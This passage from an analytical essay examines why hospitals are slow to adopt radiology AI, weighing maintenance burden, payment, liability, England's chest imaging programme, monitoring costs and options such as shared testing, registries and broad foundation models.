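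In the Netherlands, the share of radiology centres using commercial AI rose from one in five in 2020 to at least one in three in 2022 (*Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands*). Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice.

Counts of scans are the rarest measure of uptake. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reports that a national programme in England had used AI to help read 3.2 million chest X-rays. England does over 7 million a year, so this is about a fifth of those taken since the programme's first hospitals went live in spring 2024. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, published a month earlier, says the tools had already helped more than 4 million patients. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same programme,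 since each patient must have had at least one X-ray. Neither figure shows how often a radiologist looked at the AI's result, and in Montreal most results probably went unread.

### The argument about single-task models

Deena Mousa argues in Works in Progress that maintenance slows the uptake of imaging AI. Most models answer only one question, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and each hospital has to revalidate or retrain every one. Most models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together make up only a minority of US imaging.

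If each model suits 2% of a hospital's scans and no two models overlap, ten models cover 20% of the scans and answer one question about each. The hospital has to test, connect and monitor all ten, and radiologists still have to read every scan in full. This slows uptake only if hospitals notice the poor return and stop buying after the first model or two, which Mousa doesn't test. Mousa's article mainly explains why AI hasn't replaced radiologists, and it gives as much weight to legal limits and to the other parts of a radiologist's job.

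Some of the survey results fit the argument. Most hospitals with FDA-cleared products had only one or two in 2022. Imaging AI was used by 35% of smaller hospitals, which spread the upkeep over fewer scans, and 54% of those with more than 100 beds. The gap is wider for models that use health records. Healthcare Dive reports that 86% of hospitals in health systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent ones.

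But small and independent hospitals also have less money for licences, and a hospital with one product in 2022 may have just been starting out. The surveys can't separate these explanations from the burden of maintenance.

All 43 health systems in the Becker's survey were adopting software that writes clinical notes from a conversation. Installing it can take a lot of work, as in the US health system that needed a team of ten, but a doctor can use it at almost every appointment, so the work is spread over far more uses than it is with a stroke model. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reported that the newer technology had overtaken the older one by 2026.

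This suggests that hospitals will accept a lot of work for a tool that many clinicians can use every day. But buyers also seem more satisfied with note-writing software than with imaging AI. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 53% of the health systems had a high level of success with AI for documentation. Works in Progress reports 19% for radiology, probably from the same survey. Hospitals may be buying fewer imaging models because the models help less, regardless of how much maintenance they need.

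### Payment

The history of mammography software is good evidence that payment affects adoption more than maintenance does. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Radiologists got $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with the software. By 2010, they were using it on about 74% of US mammograms, according to Works in Progress.

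This was single-task software, and it didn't work well. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that had introduced the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In 2018, Medicare stopped paying extra for its use.

So clinics widely adopted a single-task product with little proven benefit when someone paid them to use it. Mammography suits such a product unusually well, though, because the same question matters on every scan. A model for a rare finding would need a much larger fee per use to cover the same upkeep. The example also doesn't show how much the clinics spent checking the software. If they spent almost nothing, it is weak evidence about hospitals that do the checks properly.

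### Unproven benefit

A hospital may also turn down a model because it doesn't expect it to help patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of more than 93,000 chest X-rays requested by family doctors at five English hospital trusts. In one group, AI flagged the abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could read them first.

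One trial used AI to change the order in which radiologists read chest X-rays, but changed nothing else on the patient's route to a diagnosis. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that patients did not get a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis any sooner. The researchers advise against using AI to reorder the reading list in this setting.

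The trial doesn't rule out other benefits. The AI and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30%), and experts who reviewed these found something that needed action in 6,750. Radiologists may have missed some of these findings, but the count doesn't show how many. Checking this thoroughly can take a lot of work. At three minutes per X-ray, reviewing the disagreements would take about 1,400 hours.

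Doubts about the benefit of AI are common even where it is widely used. The neuroradiology departments saw little effect on their workload and worried about accuracy and false alarms. A hospital with the same doubts might reject a model even if maintaining it cost nothing.

### Liability, coverage and trust

Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, according to Works in Progress. Some insurers cover only scans that a doctor has reviewed, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". These rules mainly affect software that reports scans by itself, but a radiologist signs the report with almost all current products.

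Liability can still make assistive products less attractive, because a radiologist who has to read the whole scan anyway saves little time. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Even a tool that halved interpretation time would free only 18% of their time, and a single-task model would save much less.

A shortage of suitable products can also limit the uptake of imaging AI, separately from maintenance. The review *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* notes that commercial tools mostly address common adult conditions. Children's departments therefore have few products to choose from, and they have too few patients to justify the cost of some of them. Cheaper maintenance would help justify that cost, but it would not increase the number of products.

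Staff also have reasons to distrust AI. Works in Progress cites a 2011 review in which clinicians were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a system gave them bad advice than when they had no help. In recent surveys, however, distrust doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Alamoudi and Abdallah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Integration in Radiology in Saudi Arabia*, found that radiology staff viewed AI favourably but were less confident that their workplaces were ready for it. The staff rated cost and weak digital infrastructure among the main barriers.

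In *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a small survey of Austrian doctors, 17 of 21 non-users said they had no AI tool at work. Technical integration troubled 9 of 23 users but only 5 of 21 non-users, so people may underestimate the work of integration until they have done it.

Cost and integration come up in nearly every survey. They were among the main barriers for the neuroradiology departments, along with limited evidence that the tools work. Dutch centres named money and IT as barriers. In 2022, US hospitals with and without AI most often named high costs and the need for a return on investment.

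"Cost" in these answers could mean the licence, the upkeep or both. The earlier cost estimates suggest it is mostly the licence. "Integration" is closer to the work each hospital has to repeat, but it covers only part of that work.

### England's chest imaging programme

The fullest account of many hospitals adopting imaging AI together comes from England. In June 2023 NHS England announced the AI Diagnostic Fund, which provided £21 million for AI that reads chest X-rays or chest CT scans. The money went to 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, an average of about £318,000 each. Twelve regional imaging networks took part, although *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) counts eleven, probably because one joined late.

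NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and the hospitals to start using AI in December. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* gives the actual dates for three networks that the researchers studied closely:

| Network | Contract signed | Delay in signing | First and last use date | Time from contract to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
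| Plan | November 2023 | – | December 2023 | 1 month |
| A | March 2024 | 4 months | September to December 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
| B | May 2024 | 6 months | July to December 2024 | 2 to 7 months |
| C | September 2024 | 10 months | January 2025 | 4 months |

Of the 66 trusts, 24 were using AI by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. In *From Pilot to National Infrastructure*, the supplier Harrison.ai says that every site in the programme that chose its software is now live.

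Most of the early delay arose before the hospitals could do any local testing. The first hospitals in the three networks went live a combined 29 months late, and late contracts account for 20 of those months. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some panel members felt they didn't know enough about AI to compare them. Some losing suppliers alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks could not sign contracts for their hospitals, so some appointed one trust to lead, while in others every trust did its own contracting.

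After signing, each trust had to connect the software to its own PACS and reading list, get safety and data protection approval, and train staff. Many trusts would accept only their own approval forms, so a network had to redo the same documents for each one. Some approval committees met rarely. At one trust, a safety officer sped up the process by assessing the risk documents at a project meeting.

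One network had already moved its hospitals onto shared IT systems, so it avoided much of the repeated work. Another used the programme to move its hospitals onto shared systems, which delayed its first AI product but should make future ones easier to install.

Staff shortages slowed all of the work. Hospitals with a dedicated project manager made better progress than those where clinicians managed the project on top of their normal duties. One network lead told Ramsay and colleagues that hospitals might waste much of a two-year contract by taking too long to install the software. If the two years start at signing, a hospital that takes nine months to go live loses more than a third of the contract.

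As an early form of evaluation, the programme also required hospitals to supply data on how their chest imaging worked before AI. NHS England released the money only once they had done so. Seven of the ten networks studied found this difficult, often because staff had to link records from different systems.

These delays involved software that performs many tasks rather than one. Six networks chose a chest X-ray product from Annalise.ai, now sold by Harrison.ai, that can detect up to 124 findings, according to *Transformational AI diagnostic tool made available to radiologists in over 40 NHS*. A broad product still needs a contract, a connection, approvals and training at every hospital. If the hospitals had bought separate models for just ten of those findings, they might have had to do much of this work ten times.

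### Costs and results in England

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports that setting up the software cost fairly little by the standards of a radiology department. But hospitals recorded costs afterwards and left gaps, and the figures may miss some of the burden on staff who left their usual work to run the project.

The evaluation found that AI lowered overall costs compared with the period just before it, while the improvement in patients' health was "negligible". The case for AI therefore depends almost entirely on the savings, and it no longer holds if the costs left out of the evaluation are larger than those savings.

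Where the researchers could measure it, the software prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Hospitals were more likely to report X-rays with suspected cancer within 24 hours than less urgent ones. These figures leave out false alarms. The effects differed between trusts, with some calling more patients back for follow-up than before and others fewer, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Results were better where CT scanners had spare capacity, presumably because a quicker X-ray report doesn't help much if the patient then has to wait for a CT.

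One trust lost its software altogether when the supplier went bankrupt, which is a risk of depending on an outside company for upkeep.

In June 2026 the UK government announced another £20 million to bring AI for chest X-rays to every English trust by 2029. If all of it goes to the 58 acute trusts outside the first round, they will get an average of about £345,000 each, slightly more than in the first round. The new timetable is much more realistic because it allows about three years instead of the original six months.

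The government says radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans, whereas the most complex cases used to take eight. These figures don't show that AI halved the time. Ramsay and colleagues found that some networks had also introduced standard reporting codes or reorganised their reporting, and that some of these changes were reducing backlogs before the AI was switched on. LungIMPACT was randomised, so it could separate the effect of AI from other changes. It found a 13-hour reduction and no earlier diagnosis.

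The government announced this three months after LungIMPACT's results came out. Eight of the ten networks studied had planned to use AI to prioritise patients, which had no significant effect on diagnosis in the trial. Weak evidence of benefit didn't stop the expansion when public money was available.

### Whether monitoring costs hold hospitals back

Many hospitals that use AI do little monitoring. In the 2022 US survey, 31% of the hospitals with FDA-cleared imaging AI monitored it at set intervals. Another 34% did so occasionally or when a problem came up, and 23% did no monitoring. These answers come from roughly 135 hospitals, so each figure could be off by about 7 percentage points through chance alone.

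Most respondents were chief medical officers, and two-thirds of all respondents completed the survey without consulting anyone, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts. Some may not have known what the radiology department did. When asked whether the hospital had tested its tools on images from its own patients, 26% said it had tested all the tools, 18% some and 21% none, while 24% weren't sure.

The English hospitals were similar. One of the researchers told the Nuffield Trust that the biggest surprise was how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the effects of AI. A trust's ability to do this monitoring apparently did not affect whether it got the money.

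Hospitals that skip monitoring or local testing don't pay for it, so its cost can't be what stops them from buying more AI models. Licence fees, connecting the software to hospital systems and doubts about its benefit are more likely obstacles for them.

But surveys of AI users leave out the hospitals that decided against AI because of the maintenance work. A careful hospital might read the professional guidance, decide it can't spare the staff to follow it, and buy nothing. It would appear in the survey as a non-user that gave "cost" as a barrier. If careless hospitals adopt AI and careful ones hold back, users will do little monitoring even though the burden of monitoring slows uptake.

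Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, surveyed 2,174 hospitals, of which 31.5% used generative AI in 2024 and 24.7% planned to within a year. Hospitals that thoroughly evaluated their predictive AI were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already. Careful evaluation may delay a purchase without preventing it. But the survey was taken at one point in time and didn't cover imaging, and these hospitals may have waited for other reasons, such as a slower budget process.

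### Testing, integration and future duties

The evidence that work before launch slows uptake is much stronger. In England, hospitals took two to nine months after signing a contract to get the software running, instead of the planned one month. Connecting the software, testing it and getting it approved took up much of that time. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* describes similar administrative and technical obstacles at a Swedish hospital, where one employee said the IT department stops AI at many places.

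In England this work mostly delayed AI and rarely seems to have prevented it, since at least 43 of the 66 trusts eventually went live. But those trusts had a national grant and a deadline. A hospital that has to pay for everything itself might decide against starting the same nine months of work. The English evaluation also couldn't separate the delay due to local testing from the delays due to training, approvals and staff shortages, so it doesn't show how much time a ready-made test would have saved.

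Upkeep could also lead hospitals to drop products they already have. Several Dutch centres had stopped using some of their AI products by 2022, although 60% of centres said AI was adding value. A hospital might drop a product because of its upkeep, its price or its poor results, and a count of discontinued products doesn't show which of these was the reason.

Monitoring could be a bigger obstacle if it becomes compulsory. Based on the earlier example, a hospital that has 20 models and now does almost no checks would need at least 800 hours a year for case review alone. The EU's duties for high-risk AI and the American College of Radiology's accreditation programme have not yet started, so current adoption figures can't show their full effect. Some hospitals may already be holding back because they expect such duties, but the surveys didn't cover this.

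No published study appears to isolate the effect of maintenance from that of other barriers. Ramsay and colleagues interviewed staff in detail, but they list "monitoring and integration costs" as a single barrier. A trial could isolate the effect of maintenance by offering free testing and monitoring to a random half of hospitals while all of them paid the same licence fee. If 40% of hospitals would normally buy a model within a year, the trial would need about 170 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%.

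The 58 English trusts still waiting for AI are too few for that trial, and most will probably adopt it anyway because the government is paying. NHS England could still use them to measure how much of the delay comes from testing. It could give a random half of them a ready-made local test and staff to run it, then compare how soon the two groups go live.

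## Ways to share or reduce the work

Hospitals that buy the same model repeat much of each other's work. They can share some of it, leave some to a vendor or professional body, or buy fewer, broader models. Each hospital still needs a local check, but some of these options make that check much less work.

### Orchestration platforms

An orchestration platform gives the hospital one connection for all its models. In October 2026, AZmed's X-ray models became available on RapidAI's platform, which has more than 50 applications and more than 2,500 hospital customers, according to Imaging Technology News' *AZ Med X-ray AI Applications Now Available on RapidAI’s Enterprise Platform* (2026). These figures come from the company and don't show how many applications a typical hospital has switched on.

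Large hospital groups can install many models quickly. Mercy (2026), a US group that works with the AI company Aidoc, reports that it introduced 13 imaging AI products at more than 50 hospitals in four months. In the English chest imaging programme, hospitals took two to nine months to start using one product after signing a contract. The platform may not explain the difference, because Mercy is a single organisation, while many English trusts insisted on their own approvals. The four-month figure also doesn't measure how accurate each product is at each hospital.

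A hospital that uses a platform still has to test every model locally, set its thresholds, audit it and manage its updates. If all 13 of Mercy's products run at 50 hospitals, the group has 650 combinations of product and hospital to check. Reviewing 200 cases a quarter for each combination, at three minutes per case, would take 26,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time jobs. Pooling the hospitals and reviewing 200 cases a quarter for each product would take 520 hours a year.

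### Testing once for a whole network

Hospitals in a network can pool their cases. If seven small hospitals each see 20 confirmed cases a year, together they have 140, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in one year instead of seven. They also need only one test plan, one analysis and one panel of expert readers.

The pooled figure can hide a failure at one hospital. If the model's sensitivity is 92% at six of the hospitals and 60% at the seventh, which has a different scanner, the pooled sensitivity is about 87%, which many hospitals would accept. Each hospital should also look at its own 20 cases. If each one suspends the model after 5 or more misses, as in the earlier example, the seventh hospital has a 95% chance of catching the problem. The chance that at least one of the other six suspends the model unnecessarily is about 10%.

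Each hospital still has to check its own connection and work out the PPV at its own disease rate. Pooling works best when the hospitals have the same scanners and software. Some networks are moving towards shared systems. For example, OSF HealthCare is extending RapidAI's platform to all 18 of its hospitals in Illinois and Michigan, according to Imaging Technology News' *OSF Healthcare, RapidAI Expand Enterprise AI Partnership* (2026). Nobody appears to have measured how many hours a shared accuracy test saves.

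### The Assess-AI registry

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI that does part of the monitoring for hospitals. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe how it works:

1. The hospital installs software called ACR Connect, which removes patients' identities and sends the registry the AI results, the radiology reports and details of each scan.
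2. A language model reads each report and decides whether it mentions the finding.
3. The registry calculates how often the AI and the report agree, which it calls concordance, and displays the trend next to figures from other hospitals.
4. Staff open the cases that disagree, look at the images and decide which answer was right.

This saves the hospital from writing its own code to extract and analyse the data. Thousands of US imaging facilities already send data to the College's other registries, so many have ACR Connect or an older version of it. The hospital still has to do the first local test, connect its AI products to the registry, decide how large a drop needs investigating, and fix the cause.

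A hospital working alone can't compare its results with those of other hospitals. If concordance falls everywhere after a new version comes out, the model is the likely cause. If it falls at only one hospital, staff there should look for a change in their scanners, patients or routing.

Concordance alone is a poor basis for comparing hospitals, however. Here are three invented ones whose reports are always correct:

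| Hospital | Patients with the disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Concordance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 90% | 95% | 94.0% |
| B | 2% | 90% | 95% | 94.9% |
| C | 2% | 60% | 95% | 94.3% |

The model misses 40% of the disease at hospital C, yet concordance is higher there than at hospital A. Staff therefore need to look separately at the cases reported as positive. Even then, the registry relies on radiology reports, so it misses the same errors as a hospital's own audit against those reports.

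Coombs and colleagues say that central dashboards reduce manual auditing, but they don't report how many hours are saved. Their examples, such as a scanner upgrade that lowers concordance, are illustrations rather than results. Two of the three authors work for the College, and the third holds a post on its informatics commission.

### Evaluation and monitoring with the vendor's help

In August 2026, twelve large US health systems formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc. The consortium aims to design ways of working with AI, measure their effect on the safety, quality and speed of diagnosis, and turn what works into practices other hospitals can adopt (Aidoc, 2026). The members, which include Mercy and Northwell Health, care for nearly 20 million patients a year. They expect to share their first results in 2027.

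The consortium could save other hospitals from designing their own tests and procedures. But Aidoc supplies both the AI model and the platform that monitors it. ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* (2026) points out that the project is not a vendor-neutral comparison of products and calls it "an intention rather than evidence". Separate results for each site and scanner, including the sites where the software did badly, would be much more useful to outside hospitals than averages across twelve large systems.

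Some vendors also offer to monitor their own products. Lunit, which makes AI for mammograms, announced such a service in November 2026. The service uses each site's data to track the AI's performance and changes in the screening programme's figures. Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026) reports that customers had asked for a way to oversee the AI without commissioning separate studies or adding another company's tools.

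The vendor is well placed to monitor its model because it knows which version each site has and can compare scores across customers. But it has a conflict of interest, because it wants the hospital to renew the contract and also decides which measures the hospital sees and what counts as a warning. For instance, Lunit's dashboard could show a steady recall rate while the model misses more cancers and raises more false alarms.

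A hospital can limit this risk without duplicating the whole service. It can keep its own copy of every score, then list the women diagnosed with cancer in the past year and count how many the model flagged. If its count differs from the vendor's, it can ask the vendor about specific cases. The contract should let the hospital export the scores and keep them after it stops using the service.

### AI agents that monitor and retrain models

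Tzanis and Klontzas (2025), in *ReclAIm*, built a system of AI agents that does much of the technical work. A user types a request in ordinary language, and one agent passes the work to three others, which test a model, compare its results with earlier ones and retrain it if any measure has dropped by more than 5%. The researchers used the system to train 18 models on public collections of brain MRI, chest CT and chest X-rays, then tested each model on images it had not seen.

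The system found that performance had dropped in 8 of the 18 models and retrained those 8. In the most extreme case, a model had gone from correctly identifying 92% of one class of chest CT images to 18%, and retraining brought it back to within about 2% of the original figure. Another model recovered only partly. Computing took about 17 seconds per model for a round of tests and five minutes for retraining.

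This is weak evidence that the system can handle drift. Only one of the five collections was split by date, and it accounts for two of the eight drops. The other six came from random splits, with no change in scanners, patients or time. Some of these six drops were probably due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy will fall by more than 5% from one set of 200 images to another about 7% of the time by chance, and the system checks several measures, which gives more opportunities for a chance drop. The fall from 92% to 18% is far too large to be chance, so it suggests an unstable model or a fault in the data.

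ReclAIm also needs confirmed diagnoses for the new images, and hospitals usually lack these diagnoses. Tzanis and Klontzas call it a prototype. It doesn't link its records to the version in clinical use, and they say a person should approve each update. They built it on GPT-4.1. A newer language model would probably run the workflow more reliably, but it couldn't supply missing biopsy results. A hospital can't use such a system on a commercial product unless the manufacturer allows retraining, so for now ReclAIm mainly suits hospitals that build their own models.

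### Models that cover many findings

A hospital can also reduce the work by replacing several single-task models with one broader model. Some of these use a foundation model, trained on a wide range of data. By December 2026 the FDA had authorised several products that look for many findings:

| Product | Scan | Findings | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a2z-Unified-Triage | Abdomen and pelvis CT | 7 | Cleared November 2025 |
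| Aidoc CARE Multi-triage CT Body | Chest, abdomen and pelvis CT | 11 | Cleared January 2026 |
| Aidoc CARE Multi-Triage CT | Chest and abdomen CT | 4 | Cleared March 2026 |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Chest X-ray | Several, including nodules and collapsed lung | Announced September 2026 |

The two Aidoc products and DeepHealth's product use foundation models. Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) describes DeepHealth's product as reportedly one of the first of its kind for chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device* reports that the a2z product covers all seven findings, including a blocked bowel and an inflamed pancreas, through a single integration.

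A vendor's number of cleared findings doesn't show how many models a hospital has to manage. Pennic (2026), in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)*, reports that Qure.ai has passed 40 cleared findings, but it did so by adding separate products. The broadest products are still in development. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Aidoc is working on software that would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. Like Harrison.ai's report-drafting software, it has only a breakthrough designation so far.

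### What the FDA record shows

The FDA (2026) record for Aidoc's 11-finding product shows how much testing each finding still needs. The software alerts staff to urgent problems such as appendicitis, a blocked bowel or an injured spleen. Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans from six US sites. About half of the scans showed the finding, and three radiologists provided the reference standard. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% for kidney stones causing a blockage to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and specificity ranged from 95.7% to 99.3%.

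In 100 patients with none of the 11 conditions, these specificities would produce about 27 false alerts in total. If the errors were unrelated, 24 of the 100 patients would get at least one. The true number could be lower, because errors may cluster on the same scans and many of the test patients had other diseases that can trigger false alerts. Eleven separate models with the same specificities would produce as many false alerts.

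Each finding also has five possible threshold settings, or 55 in all. For abscesses, the default setting detected 132 of 139 cases and raised 6 false alarms in 141 other scans. The strictest setting detected 131 cases and raised 2 false alarms. If 1% of patients have an abscess, these figures imply a PPV of 18% at the default setting and 40% at the strictest. The improvement comes from only four fewer false alarms, so a hospital would have to check it locally before relying on it.

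Aidoc got the product cleared using a predicate that does a single task, detecting a tear in the aorta. A narrow product can therefore serve as the 510(k) predicate for a broad one, at least when both only alert staff to urgent scans. But Aidoc still had to file a separate application, with another 280 scans for each finding, to add the four findings that the FDA cleared in March.

### One broad model or 20 single-task models

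Suppose a hospital replaces 20 single-task models with one model that covers the same 20 findings. The hours below use the earlier workload assumptions, with 10 hours per update to run the old and new versions and 2.5 hours per finding to review the cases where they disagree.

| | 20 single-task models | One 20-finding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections | 20 | 1 |
| Accuracy estimates | 20 | 20 |
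| Thresholds | 20 | Up to 20 |
| Case review per year | 800 hours | 800 hours |
| Testing updates per year | 250 hours | 60 hours |
| Findings that one update can change | 1 | 20 |

Including 56 hours for false drift alarms in both cases, the yearly total falls 17%, from about 1,100 hours to about 920. These hours leave out installation, contracts and security reviews, where the broad model saves much more. Test scans are also easier to collect, because one scan can be used to test for several findings. Aidoc's 11 tests of 280 scans each would have needed 3,080 scans without any overlap, but it used 1,769.

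Updates become riskier, though. If a new version gets better at detecting 19 findings but worse at detecting bowel blockages, the hospital has to accept or refuse the whole update, unless it can switch off single findings. With separate models, it could refuse only the bowel blockage update. Depending on the design, retraining the part of the software that handles one finding may leave the others unchanged, but a new foundation model could affect all of them.

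Testing 20 findings at once also makes it harder to tell a real decline from chance. If staff test each finding at the usual 5% level and the tests are independent, an update that changes nothing has a 64% chance of making the AI look worse on at least one finding. Testing each finding at the 0.25% level lowers this chance to 5%, but detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% then takes about 139 confirmed cases per finding instead of 69.

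Some makers can update their models more freely than others. Aidoc's 11-finding product has no authorised change control plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database, so a significant change would generally need a new application. The a2z product has an authorised plan, according to 510k Database's *K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*, an unofficial copy of FDA data. A hospital that buys the a2z product should ask which changes the plan allows and whether the vendor will announce each one.

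### Whether broad training makes models more consistent

A supporter of foundation models could reply that this comparison assumes their performance varies between hospitals as much as that of single-task models. Training data from many hospitals, scanners and diseases includes more of the variation a model will encounter in use. The model may therefore rely less on patterns specific to one hospital, and each local test could be smaller.

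Some evidence supports this. In tests by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, starting from a foundation model helped keep scores calibrated in new settings. The lung cancer model whose AUC hardly changed across three makes of slide scanner also used a foundation model, but it did worse on small samples from two outside hospitals.

Training on data from more hospitals doesn't guarantee better results either. The pneumonia model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH used the hospital each X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. But it had only two sources of data, and recognising any one source would be less useful to a foundation model trained on hundreds. Covering many findings is different from training on many hospitals' data, and it also doesn't guarantee good local results. The chest X-ray model that failed Trillium's local test looks for ten kinds of finding.

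Aidoc's FDA tests don't settle the question, because their main accuracy figures combine all six sites. On average, each site supplied about 47 scans per finding, about 24 of which showed the finding. A sensitivity of 95% measured on 24 cases has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so these tests were too small to show a moderate difference between sites. No published study appears to compare a broad model with single-task models on the same patients at several hospitals. The consortium's members could do such a study, since they have the patients and already use Aidoc's software.

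Even a model with the same sensitivity and specificity at every hospital would leave some local work, because its PPV depends on how common the condition is. With the published sensitivity and specificity for kidney stones, PPV would be about 77% in an emergency department where 10% of patients have a blocked stone, and 23% in a clinic where 1% do. The hospital would also have to check that the right scans reach the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* concludes that foundation models may solve some technical problems but do not replace independent validation where hospitals will use them. Broad training could eventually justify smaller local tests, but the published results are too limited to justify them now.

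### What suits a small hospital

A small hospital gains most from joining a network that tests each model once and shares the results. The hospital then needs to test only about 20 of its own cases to check for gross failure. If no network is available, Assess-AI is the next best choice for a US hospital, particularly one that already sends data to the American College of Radiology. It provides analysis that a small department doesn't have the staff to do, though someone still has to review the disagreements.

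Buying a separate platform makes less sense for a hospital with only two or three models, because it would save few connections. Using a platform that a larger network already runs is more practical, since the network can do most of the setup. Vendor monitoring is also reasonable for a small hospital if the hospital keeps its own scores and does the yearly count of confirmed cases. A small hospital can wait for the consortium's results and should leave automatic retraining to hospitals with their own developers.

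One broad model for a common type of scan may suit a small hospital better than several narrow ones, because it needs fewer connections and the hospital can combine results across findings to detect a general decline sooner. Suppose the hospital does 2,000 CT scans a year and each of 11 findings appears in 1% of them. It sees 20 cases of each finding a year, so collecting the 69 needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes almost three and a half years. Combining all 11 findings gives 220 cases a year, so the hospital has 69 in under four months. This helps if, for example, a new scanner makes the model worse at every finding, but a fault that affects only one finding would still be hard to notice.
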